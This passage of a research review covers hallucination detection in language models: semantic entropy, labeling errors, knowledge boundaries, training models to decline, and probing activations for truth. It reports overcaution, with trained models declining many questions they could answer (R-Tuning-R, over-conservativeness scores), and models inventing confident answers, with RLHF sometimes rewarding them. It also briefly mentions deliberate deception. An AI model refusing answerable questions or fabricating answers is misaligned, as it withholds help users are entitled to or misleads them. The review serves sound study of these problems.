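Here |C| is the number of groups. The printed formula takes a plain average over the groups, so a group with a probability of 0.1 counts as much as one with 0.9. For the two groups in the Paris example, it gives 1.20 instead of 0.33. Averaging over all the sampled answers would avoid this problem, because common meanings would come up more often.

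The 2024 version first rescales the group probabilities so that they add up to 1, and then weights each group by its probability:

P(Cᵢ | x) = p(Cᵢ | x) / Σⱼ p(Cⱼ | x)

SE(x) ≈ −Σ P(Cᵢ | x) ln P(Cᵢ | x)

The rescaling is necessary because adjusting for length raises the probabilities of long answers, so the total can exceed 1. Farquhar and colleagues say they changed the formula because the new version gave much better results, and that the two versions should have the same expected value. *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2024) calls the original estimator improper because it assumes that one can sample meanings directly, when one can only sample wordings. In their tests, a corrected version also performed better.

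The *Nature* paper added a discrete version that needs no token probabilities. It estimates each group's probability as its share of the samples. If seven of ten answers mean "Paris" and three mean "Lyon", the estimates are 0.7 and 0.3, and the entropy is 0.61. With ten samples, the entropy ranges from zero, when all the answers agree, to 2.30, when all ten differ. This version ignores how probable each sampled answer was, so one with a probability of 0.95 counts the same as one with a probability of 0.05. It can also miss rare meanings, since a meaning that the model gives 5% of the time has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten samples. Despite this, Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well as the full version. It also allowed semantic entropy to be used on the same closed chat models as *SelfCheckGPT*.

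### The results in *Nature*

The main experiment tested six models on five tasks, for a total of 30 combinations. The tasks were trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google searches and school mathematics problems, with 400 test questions each. The models were three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct and one of Mistral Instruct, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. They had to answer in full sentences. They did not see the supporting passages that come with some of the datasets, because they made too few mistakes to study when they had the passages.

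For each question, Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers at a temperature of 1 to calculate the entropy. They drew another at a temperature of 0.1, which stays close to the model's most probable answer, and GPT-4 judged whether it matched the reference answer. GPT-3.5 replaced DeBERTa for the grouping. The average AUROCs were:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
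| Entropy over wordings | 0.691 |
| Classifier on hidden states | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. It beat the entropy of the wordings by 0.10, several times its lead in 2023. The lead probably grew partly because the answers were now full sentences. There are few ways to write "Paris" as a short answer but many ways to put it in a sentence, so grouping answers by meaning has more to correct. The new formula and the repaired code may explain some of the remaining increase.

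The comparison with hidden states is weaker evidence about what those states contain, because the classifier was a logistic regression on the model's final hidden state, trained on only 400 questions per dataset. Farquhar and colleagues infer from its low score that arbitrary errors are a principal kind of error, since a trained classifier can learn to recognize any kind, whereas semantic entropy recognizes only arbitrary ones. This follows only if the classifier was good at finding the other kinds, and with so little training data it may not have been.

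Because semantic entropy also beat P(True), Farquhar and colleagues suggest that models are better at "knowing what they don't know" than Kadavath and colleagues had argued, but "just don't know they know what they don't know". In other words, the variation among a model's answers contained information about its mistakes that the model did not use when asked to judge one of those answers. But P(True) improved with model size, so the gap may be smaller for more capable models.

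The method's most important weakness is that semantic entropy is zero when a model's answer is wrong in the same way every time. Farquhar and colleagues exclude these cases from their definition of confabulation, but the AUROCs count every kind of mistake. They therefore describe the results as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. The table still shows the performance to expect when the goal is to avoid wrong answers of all kinds. In the blog post, Farquhar and colleagues say that a low score can rule out a "careless error" with moderate confidence, but not false beliefs from training, a new setting that training did not prepare the model for, or deliberate deception.

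### Biographies by GPT-4

A biography contains many claims, and two versions may differ simply because one describes a person's family and the other their career. *SelfCheckGPT* deals with this by comparing each sentence with 20 whole biographies. Farquhar and colleagues instead turned each claim into questions. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. GPT-4 then split the biographies into 150 claims, which the researchers checked by hand, finding 45 false.

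For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer. GPT-4 answered each question three times, as briefly as possible, and the researchers calculated the discrete semantic entropy of these three answers together with the original claim. If more than half the answers to a question contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", they set the entropy for that question to its maximum. They then averaged the entropy over the six questions to get the claim's final score.

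They also relaxed the test for shared meaning, counting two answers as the same if either entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This rule would group "1998" with "1 October 1998", which avoids the mistake in the BSkyB example.

The method had a higher AUROC than two alternatives. One asked GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. The other was a version of P(True), estimated from ten replies, with the regenerated answers in the prompt. Removing the claims the method rated most suspicious also raised the accuracy of the rest more than removing those flagged by the alternatives, until about a fifth of the claims were gone. After that, P(True) was slightly better.

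The test covered only 150 claims about 21 people, so the differences between methods are uncertain. The procedure is also long. Farquhar and colleagues found that most of its errors came from the step of writing the questions, which sometimes missed obvious aspects of a claim.

### Reducing the number of samples

The biography test required 18 additional answers for every claim, or 2,700 in total, not counting the calls to write questions and compare answers. For a single short question, Farquhar and colleagues estimated that the method takes roughly ten times as much computation as simply answering, although they say about five samples are enough. Comparing the answers adds to this, since ten answers form 45 pairs, and the algorithm may have to check each pair in both directions if all ten differ. Kuhn and colleagues considered the added computation minor because DeBERTa is small and most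 answers fall into a few groups. Grouping takes more computation when a large model such as GPT-3.5 does it.

One way to save samples is to extract more information from each. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, start with a range of possible distributions over meanings and narrow it after every answer, using both the count of each meaning and the probabilities of the answers. If the first answer has a probability of 0.95, all other meanings share the remaining 0.05, so the entropy is probably low and further samples would add little. If it has a probability of 0.05, the other 0.95 is still unaccounted for. The method keeps sampling until its estimate is precise enough, so easy questions get fewer samples than hard ones. It reached the same AUROC as Farquhar and colleagues' method with 59% of the samples on average.

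Aichberger and colleagues sample answers differently. Ordinary sampling finds an alternative meaning only by chance, and may produce the same answer many times first. Their method takes one answer, finds the words that matter most to its meaning, and replaces them with alternatives to which the model also assigns high probability. In "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity", changing "proposed" to "introduced" keeps the meaning, but changing "Einstein" to "Schweitzer" alters it. The model then completes the sentence from the replaced word. This procedure produces unusual meanings more often than ordinary sampling would, so the method gives each answer a lower weight to compensate. Aichberger and colleagues report better results than earlier methods with less computation.

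Other researchers avoid repeated sampling by training probes that predict semantic entropy from hidden states or by returning to token probabilities. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026), for example, calculates a score from a single response. Semantic entropy and *SelfCheckGPT* are still standard baselines. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), an audit of detectors on models small enough to run on a phone or laptop, compares them with a score based on token probabilities and another based on shared words.

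### Errors in the answer labels

All these comparisons depend on labels that say which answers were correct. Researchers rarely have people grade thousands of answers, so many have used ROUGE-L, a measure of shared words that was developed for summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference. Precision, P, is the share of the answer's words in this sequence, and recall, R, is the share of the reference's words. The usual score combines the two:

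F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as correct if this score was above 0.3. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and a model answers "The capital of France is Paris". Only one of the answer's six words matches, so it scores 0.29 and counts as wrong. If the reference is "1 October 1998", the wrong answer "1 October 1989" matches two of the three words, so it scores 0.67 and counts as correct.

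Labeling answers by word matching did little harm in 2023, when the OPT models gave short answers. Kuhn and colleagues graded 200 answers from each dataset by hand and agreed with the automatic labels on 96% for TriviaQA and 89% for CoQA. They also tried other word-matching rules, and the AUROC for semantic entropy on TriviaQA hardly changed. Later researchers used similar rules for chat models, which tend to write full sentences.

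*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested how much this matters. It scored several detectors on the same answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, first with ROUGE-L labels and then with labels from GPT-4o mini. Three people also graded 200 of the answers. They agreed that an answer was wrong in 40% of the cases where ROUGE-L marked it wrong, and in 74% of the cases where GPT-4o mini did. The sample deliberately included cases where the two automatic methods disagreed, so ROUGE-L would probably do better on ordinary answers.

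The table gives average AUROCs over three sets of questions. EigenScore and effective rank use hidden states and require no training. EigenScore measures how much the hidden states of several sampled answers differ, and effective rank measures how many independent directions a set of hidden states spans. Perplexity is based on the average log-probability per token.

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, GPT-4o mini | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, GPT-4o mini |
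|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |

EigenScore appeared better than semantic entropy on both models with ROUGE-L labels, but semantic entropy was clearly ahead with the more reliable labels. The choice of labels would therefore have led a researcher who relied on ROUGE-L to conclude that reading hidden states was an improvement on comparing answers. The result does not extend to trained probes, which the table leaves out.

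The abstract of *The Illusion of Progress* mentions drops of up to 45.9%, which overstates the effect. The figure is for perplexity on one set of questions, where the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. That is a drop of 31%, but the paper divides the difference by the new value instead of the original.

Semantic entropy did not always score highest with the better labels either. When the prompt included five examples of the desired kind of answer, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.784 on Llama, and semantic entropy had 0.773. The examples probably made the answers shorter and more uniform, leaving less variation in wording to correct for. On Mistral, semantic entropy still scored clearly higher than perplexity, with 0.732 compared to 0.645.

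### How answer length distorts the comparison

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that labeling errors unrelated to a detector's scores pull its AUROC towards 0.5 but give no detector a systematic advantage. The ranking of detectors becomes misleading when the same property affects both the labels and the scores.

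Answer length affects both the detector's score and the correctness label. Every additional token lowers an answer's probability, so a detector based on that probability treats long answers as uncertain. ROUGE-L, which is used to label answers as right or wrong, also penalizes long answers. When a model gives a correct answer in a long sentence, the detector flags it, ROUGE-L marks it wrong, and the detector is credited with catching an error the model didn't make.

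Santilli and colleagues tested eight detectors on four models and four datasets with seven ways of labeling the answers, and had people grade 450 answers. The detectors' ranking depended on the labels. When the labels came from shared words or from the similarity of text embeddings, using answer length as the uncertainty score was competitive with real detectors. Length ranked last when another language model judged the answers, and this kind of labeling also agreed best with the human grades.

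This conflicts with *The Illusion of Progress*, which reports that simple statistics such as the mean and standard deviation of answer length can match or beat semantic entropy. The two papers may have measured different things. Santilli and colleagues used the length of an answer in tokens or characters, whereas a standard deviation requires several answers. Answers that vary greatly in length probably also vary in content, so the standard deviation would probably be a crude measure of disagreement.

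The main results in *Nature* largely avoid the problem with ROUGE-L. Farquhar and colleagues found that word matching failed on full-sentence answers, so they used GPT-4 to grade them after checking its grades against people's. But Santilli and colleagues warn that a grading model can introduce another bias if it is also used in detection, because its mistakes then affect both the scores and the labels. The *Nature* experiment used GPT-3.5 to group the answers and GPT-4 to grade them. Both models come from OpenAI, so they may share some mistakes, although the check against human graders makes a large effect unlikely.

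The older kinds of label remain in use. *Lowest Span Confidence* reports one set of results with ROUGE-L labels and another in which an answer counts as correct if its embedding is similar enough to that of a reference answer. Embeddings can be a poor test of correctness, because sentences that differ only in a name or a date often have similar embeddings. Santilli and colleagues found that how well such labels agreed with human graders depended heavily on where researchers set the cutoff, and that the best cutoff varied by task.

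## Knowledge boundaries and training models to decline

In 2023, several groups began to treat what a model should do when its confidence score is low as a separate problem from producing the score. They tried to find a model's knowledge boundary and to train models to decline questions beyond it. P(IK) was a forerunner, but Kadavath and colleagues used it to predict failures, not to train a model to decline.

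### Questions that nobody can answer

Yin, Sun and colleagues tested whether 20 models recognized unanswerable questions in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023). They collected 2,858 candidate questions from websites such as Quora and HowStuffWorks, and three annotators judged each one independently. The 1,032 questions that all three considered unanswerable went into a dataset called SelfAware. In a sample of 100 of these, half were about matters of taste or philosophy. The rest had no scientific consensus on the answer, were about the distant future, or were math problems with too many unknown quantities. The researchers added 2,337 answerable questions from existing datasets, choosing those closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones.

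To score the models, a program compared each response with 16 sentences such as "The answer is unknown" and counted the response as uncertain if it was similar enough to any of them. The final score was F1, which combines precision and recall in identifying unanswerable questions. A model that always replied "The answer is unknown" would score about 47%.

GPT-4 scored 75.47%, the best result without worked examples in the prompt, and people scored 84.93%. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions generally did better. Some of this may reflect instruction-following more than self-knowledge, because the prompt told models that "The answer is unknown" was an appropriate reply.

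The gap between GPT-4 and people is also uncertain. GPT-4 answered a random sample of 100 questions, and the human score is the average for two volunteers who judged 100 questions in 30 minutes. The volunteers' published precision and recall are consistent only if 69 of the 100 questions counted as positives, but a random sample of SelfAware should have about 31 unanswerable questions and 69 answerable ones. Either the volunteers had an unusual sample, or their scores count answerable questions as positives. If their scores do, counting unanswerable questions as positives instead, as for the models, gives an average of about 74%, slightly below GPT-4.

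A question that nobody can answer differs from one that a particular model cannot answer. Everyone should decline to say for certain whether aliens exist, and a model can learn to recognize such questions from their wording. But one model may know where an obscure person worked while another does not. Yin and colleagues assumed that models had the knowledge to answer the answerable questions because the answers were on Wikipedia, yet GPT-4 got only 42.64% of them right. Admitting that it did not know the other answers would have lowered its self-knowledge score.

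### Training on a model's own mistakes

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked the model each training question once and compared its answer with the answer key. They put the questions it got right into a "certain" set and the rest into an "uncertain" set. They then trained the model on the correct answers to both sets, followed by "I am sure" for the first and "I am unsure" for the second.

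After this training, the model gives an answer and then a separate signal of how sure it is. The researchers scored this signal with average precision, which is high when right answers rank above wrong ones in confidence. They trained LLaMA 13B, an early Meta model, on half the subjects in ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, and tested it on both halves. On the subjects left out of training, average precision was 77.3, compared with 64.1 after ordinary training on the same questions. On the subjects included in training, the scores were nearly equal, at 94.4 and 94.0. With the smaller LLaMA 7B, ordinary training did better on the subjects left out.

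The questions can also be split without an answer key. In another version, the researchers sampled ten answers to each question, calculated their entropy, and treated the half of the questions with the highest entropy as uncertain. For LLaMA 13B, this gave better results than the original split on ParaRel but worse results on MMLU.

A variant called R-Tuning-R shows the downside of declining. It replaces the correct answers in the uncertain set with phrases such as "It is not known", so the model learns either to answer or to decline. The table gives LLaMA 13B's results per 100 questions, calculated from the published accuracies and response rates, then rounded.

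| Test questions | Ordinary training: right / wrong | R-Tuning-R: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, familiar subjects | 67 / 33 | 38 / 6 / 56 |
| ParaRel, unfamiliar subjects | 42 / 58 | 23 / 7 / 70 |
| MMLU, familiar subjects | 43 / 57 | 24 / 18 / 57 |
| MMLU, unfamiliar subjects | 51 / 49 | 33 / 16 / 52 |

In the first row, accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 66.5% to 87.1%. Per 100 questions, the model gave about 28 fewer wrong answers, but also about 28 fewer right ones. The trade-off was better on unfamiliar ParaRel subjects, where the model gave 51 fewer wrong answers and 19 fewer right ones.

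Much of this drawback probably comes from how the researchers split the questions. A single attempt before training is a crude test of knowledge, since a model may know a fact but fail to give it in the expected form. LLaMA got 41.5% of the familiar ParaRel questions right before training and 66.5% after ordinary training. R-Tuning-R answered only 44% of them, so it seems to have learned to decline many questions that it could have learned to answer.

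R-Tuning also transferred to questions that nobody can answer. With R-Tuning, LLaMA 13B declined 96.6% of the unanswerable questions in SelfAware, compared with 12.2% after ordinary training. This figure alone does not show good judgment, because a model that declined everything would score 100%. The smallest model trained with R-Tuning-R, with 3 billion parameters, declined 94% of the questions on familiar MMLU subjects. It was right on 22% of those it answered, no better than guessing at random among the four options.

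### Measuring excessive refusal

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, proposed separate scores for declining when a model should and declining when it should not. Both compare the model's responses before and after training:

Prudence = (questions not answered correctly before or after, and now declined) / (all questions not answered correctly before or after)

Over-conservativeness = (questions answered correctly before, and now declined) / (all questions answered correctly before)

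Honesty = ½ × (prudence + 1 − over-conservativeness)

A model that never declines or always declines has an honesty score of 50%, so a model has to decline selectively to score well.

The researchers sampled ten answers from Llama 2 Chat 13B to each of 8,000 TriviaQA questions, then trained the model on those questions. Their simplest method treated a question as known if at least one of the ten answers was right, and trained the model to decline the rest. A second method added a phrase to the answer for each known question that expressed how often the model had been right. A third used all ten answers as training examples and replaced each wrong one with a refusal. The table gives the results on other TriviaQA questions, in percent.

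| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 73.7 |
| Prompt that permits declining | 33.8 | 12.5 | 60.6 | 64.7 |
| Known if one of ten is right | 47.7 | 9.9 | 68.9 | 71.3 |
| Known answers with a confidence phrase | 58.9 | 10.7 | 74.1 | 73.3 |
| All ten attempts | 67.7 | 15.9 | 75.9 | 68.9 |

Using all ten attempts gave the highest honesty score but also caused excessive refusals most often. If a model gets a question right three times in ten, this method trains it on three right answers and seven refusals, so it will probably decline. The simplest method counts the same question as known. Choosing between the two methods is therefore partly a decision about how often a model should be right before it answers.

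The change in accuracy understates how often a model declines questions it used to answer correctly. The model trained with confidence phrases declined 10.7% of such questions, or about 8 of every 100 questions in the test, but its accuracy fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Accuracy also includes questions that the model newly got right and responses that express ignorance but contain the right answer.

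On a different set of questions, using all ten attempts led the model to decline a larger share of those it had previously answered correctly, 24.4%. It did better when questions were clearly inside or outside its knowledge. It declined 86.2% of 1,000 questions about scientific papers from 2023, which the researchers had designed to be outside its knowledge, and 9.4% of 1,000 questions that it almost certainly could answer. GPT-4's average rating of the model's general helpfulness hardly changed, falling from 8.62 to 8.56 out of 10.

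Yang and colleagues define honesty as answering what one knows and admitting what one does not. But they judge what a model knows by whether it answers correctly, so a lucky guess counts as knowledge and a false belief counts as ignorance. They argue that on general trivia, a wrong answer is more likely to be made up than to reflect a false belief. This is reasonable for obscure names and dates, but not for the popular misconceptions in *TruthfulQA*.

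*Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) also used a model's right and wrong answers to build a dataset for teaching it to decline. It added pairs of better and worse responses so the model could learn from comparisons as well as examples.

### Whether learning new facts encourages hallucination

Yang and colleagues also trained a comparison model to give the correct answer to all 8,000 questions, including the roughly one quarter whose answers it could hardly have known. Its accuracy on the 1,000 easy questions fell from 100% to 87.7%. This fits a suspicion raised earlier by John Schulman, then at OpenAI, and others that training a model to state facts it does not know teaches it to make things up.

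Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this suspicion in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question with ten different prompts. For each prompt, they recorded the answer made of the most probable tokens and 16 randomly sampled answers, for a total of 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories.

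| Category | Test | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer right with every prompt | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer right with some prompts | 23% |
| Weakly known | Most probable answer never right, but some random samples are | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer right | 36% |

The categories were largely accurate. Even after training on other facts, the model correctly answered at most 3.2% of the test questions classified as unknown.

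The researchers then trained the model on sets of the same size with different shares of unknown facts. It learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. As it learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell, which means that it gave more false answers, since it always answered. A linear equation described the relationship well:

Accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned / size of training set) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned / size of training set)

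Learning a known fact helped about as much as learning an unknown one hurt. The pattern was similar for kinds of fact not in the training set, so the harm went beyond confusion between similar questions.

In the most extreme case, the training set consisted entirely of unknown facts. When the researchers stopped training at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model still got 95.6% of the highly known test questions right. After 50 passes, when it had memorized the whole training set, it got only 55.8% right, having lost reliable access to facts it had known very well.

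Fine-tuning on new facts therefore does encourage hallucination if training continues long enough for the model to memorize them. With early stopping, removing the unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference. Training on only "highly known" facts gave an overall accuracy of 40.5%, compared with 43.6% for "maybe known" ones.

Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to the unknown facts with "I don't know", in a training set where half the facts were unknown. The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. After ordinary training, it had got 43.0% of all the questions right. For every 100 questions, it gave about 7 fewer right answers and about 35 fewer wrong ones, a much better trade-off than R-Tuning-R achieved on familiar ParaRel subjects. The models and questions were different, but it probably helped that a fact counted as unknown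 only after 170 failures instead of one.

The experiment used one model and short factual questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) notes that earlier studies generally focused on such questions and mixed different types of knowledge in training. The practical lesson still spread quickly. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta matched the examples in Llama 3's instruction training to what the model had already learned.

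### Three definitions and a difficult case

These experiments draw the boundary in different places. R-Tuning draws it at one right answer in one attempt, the simplest method in *Alignment for Honesty* at one in ten, and the PaLM experiment at one in 170. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, tries to put such definitions in order. It represents a piece of knowledge as the set of all question-and-answer pairs that could express it, and defines three nested boundaries:

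- The universal boundary contains everything that people know and can express as questions and answers.
- The parametric boundary contains what is stored in a particular model's weights, so that at least one way of asking brings out the right answer.
- The outward boundary contains what testing has confirmed, meaning that the model gives the right answer to every version of the question that someone has tried.

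An answer counts as right here if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Knowledge between the outward and parametric boundaries is "prompt-sensitive", because the model has it but produces it only when asked in the right way. Knowledge between the parametric and universal boundaries is knowledge that people have but the model lacks. SelfAware's unanswerable questions lie outside all three boundaries.

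The question of who makes the Volvo B58 bus shows how hard these definitions are to apply. People know the answer, so it is within the universal boundary. Gemma 2 9B gave "Volvo Buses" a probability close to zero, so it is outside the outward boundary. Whether it is within the parametric boundary depends on which ways of asking count. If a true-or-false question counts, the answer is within the boundary, because Gemma gave "True" a probability of 0.980 when shown "Volvo Buses". But Gemma gave "True" the same probability when shown "BMW Group", which is wrong, so this test would also put a false answer within the boundary. If only open questions count, nobody can prove that the answer is outside the boundary without trying every possible wording.

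The survey's definition also relies entirely on outputs, so its formulas leave out evidence from inside the model. A probe on Gemma's hidden states scored the right answer above the wrong ones, and other researchers have found circuits that respond differently to familiar and unfamiliar names. Such evidence might help locate the parametric boundary.

A more basic limitation is that the three boundaries describe which questions a model can answer, but not whether it can tell which ones those are. Yin and colleagues had distinguished the gaps a model recognizes, the "known unknowns", from those it does not. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* classes everything the model cannot answer as a known unknown and leaves unrecognized gaps undefined. Under that definition, a model that confidently invents an answer can have the same boundary as one that declines.

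Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, use the model's uncertainty instead. A program keeps asking a model new questions, calculates the entropy of its responses, and counts a question as within the boundary if the entropy is low. This requires no answer key, but it would also count many questions that the model consistently gets wrong. Longer responses may also look less certain, because the calculation presumably adds up the entropy over a whole response. The published formula gives the entropy of choosing one word, which could not exceed about 11 for a vocabulary of 65,000, yet the experiments used thresholds of 40 and 170.

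### Why a well-trained model might still guess

Training a model to decline assumes that its tendency to guess can be changed. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) argued that this tendency would arise even if the training data contained no errors. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts that no general rule can predict, such as who ate what for lunch on a particular day.

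If half of the lunch reports in the training data describe a lunch mentioned only once, the Good–Turing estimate from statistics implies that about half of all new reports will describe lunches that are not in the data. A model that predicts such text well must therefore assign about half its probability to lunches that are not in the data. Among these, it cannot distinguish the lunches that happened from the vastly more numerous ones that did not, so about half of the reports it generates will describe invented lunches.

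Their simplest bound holds for at least 99% of training sets:

Hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

M is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by n, the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny when the training set is large and falsehoods greatly outnumber facts.

"Calibrated" here means that the claims a model generates with a certain probability make up the same share of real text. The word usually means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A program that only repeated sentences from its training data would never hallucinate in this setting, but it would be badly miscalibrated because it would never produce the new facts that real text contains. A model can invent a detail such as what someone ate for lunch and still report, when asked, that it probably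 made the detail up, so the title does not conflict with the finding that models can judge their own answers.

The proof assumes that documents are independent, are always true and each contain at most one such fact, and that the model writes without a prompt. It also assumes that no unseen fact is far more probable than the rest. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without this last assumption, the bound weakens as the training set grows, until it rules nothing out. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship and found that the weight of each term varied considerably with the model and the data. Miscalibration is also hard to measure because it depends on the true distribution of facts, which is often unknown.

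Kalai and Vempala stress that hallucination is not inevitable. Training after the initial stage can reduce it by making the model less calibrated in their sense. Their bound also does not explain wrong sums or invented references. Neither is statistically necessary, because arithmetic follows rules that a model could learn and most published articles appear in the training data more than once.

### Changing the tests

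Kalai and colleagues generalized the argument in 2025 by comparing writing with a simpler task, sorting statements into true and false. A model that cannot tell true statements from false ones will produce some false ones. They attribute the guessing that survives later training to how tests are scored, so they propose changing the scoring of the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards. They think adding more hallucination tests would do little while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

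*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight prominent benchmarks that grade answers only as right or wrong, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench. It adds that human raters often prefer confident answers, so RLHF can reward a convincing made-up answer more than an admission of ignorance.

Suppose that a right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs k points, and declining earns nothing. If a model has a probability c of being right, answering earns c − k(1 − c) on average, so it should answer only when

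c > k / (1 + k)

With no penalty for wrong answers, any chance of being right justifies a guess. With a one-point penalty, a guess is justified only if the chance of being right is above 50%, and with a three-point penalty, only if it is above 75%.

The penalty for wrong answers can change which model scores higher. In the PaLM experiment, the model with ordinary training got 43 of every 100 questions right, and the model trained to say "I don't know" got 36. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, the first scores −14 and the second +14. With the same penalty, the two versions of LLaMA 13B nearly tie on familiar ParaRel subjects, at about 33 points each, and R-Tuning-R scores higher only with a larger penalty.

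Better scoring would therefore help, but someone has to choose the penalty for wrong answers, and the right penalty differs between medical advice and a trivia quiz. A penalty also encourages a model to decline without teaching it to recognize when it should, so it still matters how well the model's confidence predicts whether its answer is correct.

The evidence that ordinary training makes models less willing to decline is also mixed. Zhang and colleagues blamed this reluctance on training that supplies an answer to every question. Consistent with their explanation, such training lowered LLaMA 13B's refusal rate on SelfAware's unanswerable questions from 28.0% to 12.2%, but it raised LLaMA 7B's rate from 17.0% to 34.8%. The experiments did not involve leaderboards, so they do not measure how much benchmark scoring affects commercial models.

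Some widely used models still declined too rarely in 2025, including DeepSeek-V3 when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and ChatGPT in the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s test. Both tests were narrow, and neither measured how many correct answers a more cautious model would have withheld.

Research on declining has moved closer to research on confidence. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) defines its goal as a model that states its probability of being right before it answers, which is essentially P(IK). *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) adapts R-Tuning to models that receive documents from a search. What these models can answer depends partly on what the search finds.

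SelfAware is still in use, and results on it still show a trade-off between catching unanswerable questions and accuracy on answerable ones. Wang and Lu studied open models with 6 to 7 billion parameters and found that an entropy threshold caught 56.5% of the unanswerable questions, while the best of seven other methods caught 37.7%. But accuracy on the answerable questions was 76.7% with the entropy threshold and as high as 99.0% with one of the other methods. *Abstain-R1* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to teach models when to decline, reports only the refusal rate on SelfAware's unanswerable questions, so its results there do not show how many answerable questions the models declined.

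## Looking for truth in a model's activations, 2022 and 2023

A model can decline the questions it can't answer only if some signal separates what it knows from what it doesn't. Starting in December 2022, several groups looked for such a signal in a model's activations, the numbers that make up its hidden states. They asked whether a model represents a statement as true, even if it writes the opposite.

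Papers on this subject often don't distinguish between whether a statement is true, whether the model believes it, and whether the model is unsure. Here, a model "believes" a statement if it stores information that favors that statement. A model may confidently believe a popular misconception it has learned, and it may have no belief at all about a stranger's birthday. Researchers can use an answer key to check which statements are true, but they have no such key for what a model believes.

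### Finding a direction without an answer key

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to answer yes-no questions using only a model's activations. They avoided labels because they were thinking of future models whose claims people could not check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* had posed this problem a year earlier as a worst-case puzzle, and Burns, Ye and colleagues wanted to make progress on it with existing models.

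Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), writes out each question twice, such as "Are cats mammals?" followed by "Yes" and then by "No", and records the last token's hidden state for each version. The two versions differ in their final word and in whether they are true. To remove the effect of the final word, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" hidden state from each "Yes" hidden state, and does the same for "No". A linear probe then converts each result into a number between 0 and 1, called p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No".

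Training minimizes the sum of two terms, averaged over the questions:

Consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

Confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency term is zero when p⁺ and p⁻ add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could satisfy this by always outputting 0.5, so the confidence term is small only when at least one of p⁺ and p⁻ is near zero. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total loss of 0.01, two outputs of 0.5 give 0.25, and two outputs of zero give 1.

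Both terms of the loss depend only on how the probe's two outputs for the same question relate to each other, so training needs no labels. Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to have this structure. But the loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true". In their evaluation, they used labels to choose the more accurate of the two readings, though they also describe a method that in principle needs no labels.

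They tested six models on ten datasets, with equal numbers of each answer, so guessing would be right half the time. The averages below leave out one model that had been trained on nine of the datasets.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's own output | 62.8% |
| Output adjusted to give each answer equally often | 67.2% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
| Linear probe trained with labels | 83.7% |

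CCS beat the adjusted outputs by four points but scored far below the labeled probe. A direction learned from Amazon product reviews worked about as well on the other datasets as directions learned from those datasets. But most of the tasks involved classifying a review or an article, comparing two sentences or choosing the end of a story. "True" therefore often meant something like "this review is positive", and the results provide little evidence about whether models recognize false facts.

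Another test put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's adjusted outputs from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model apparently still represented the answers it had stopped giving. But the wrong answers did not mislead most of the other models, and correctly answered questions had a similar effect to wrong ones, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. CCS's accuracy also fell from 81.0% to 73.5% when it used hidden states from the part of UnifiedQA that writes the answer instead of the part that reads the question.

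### A classifier for true and false statements

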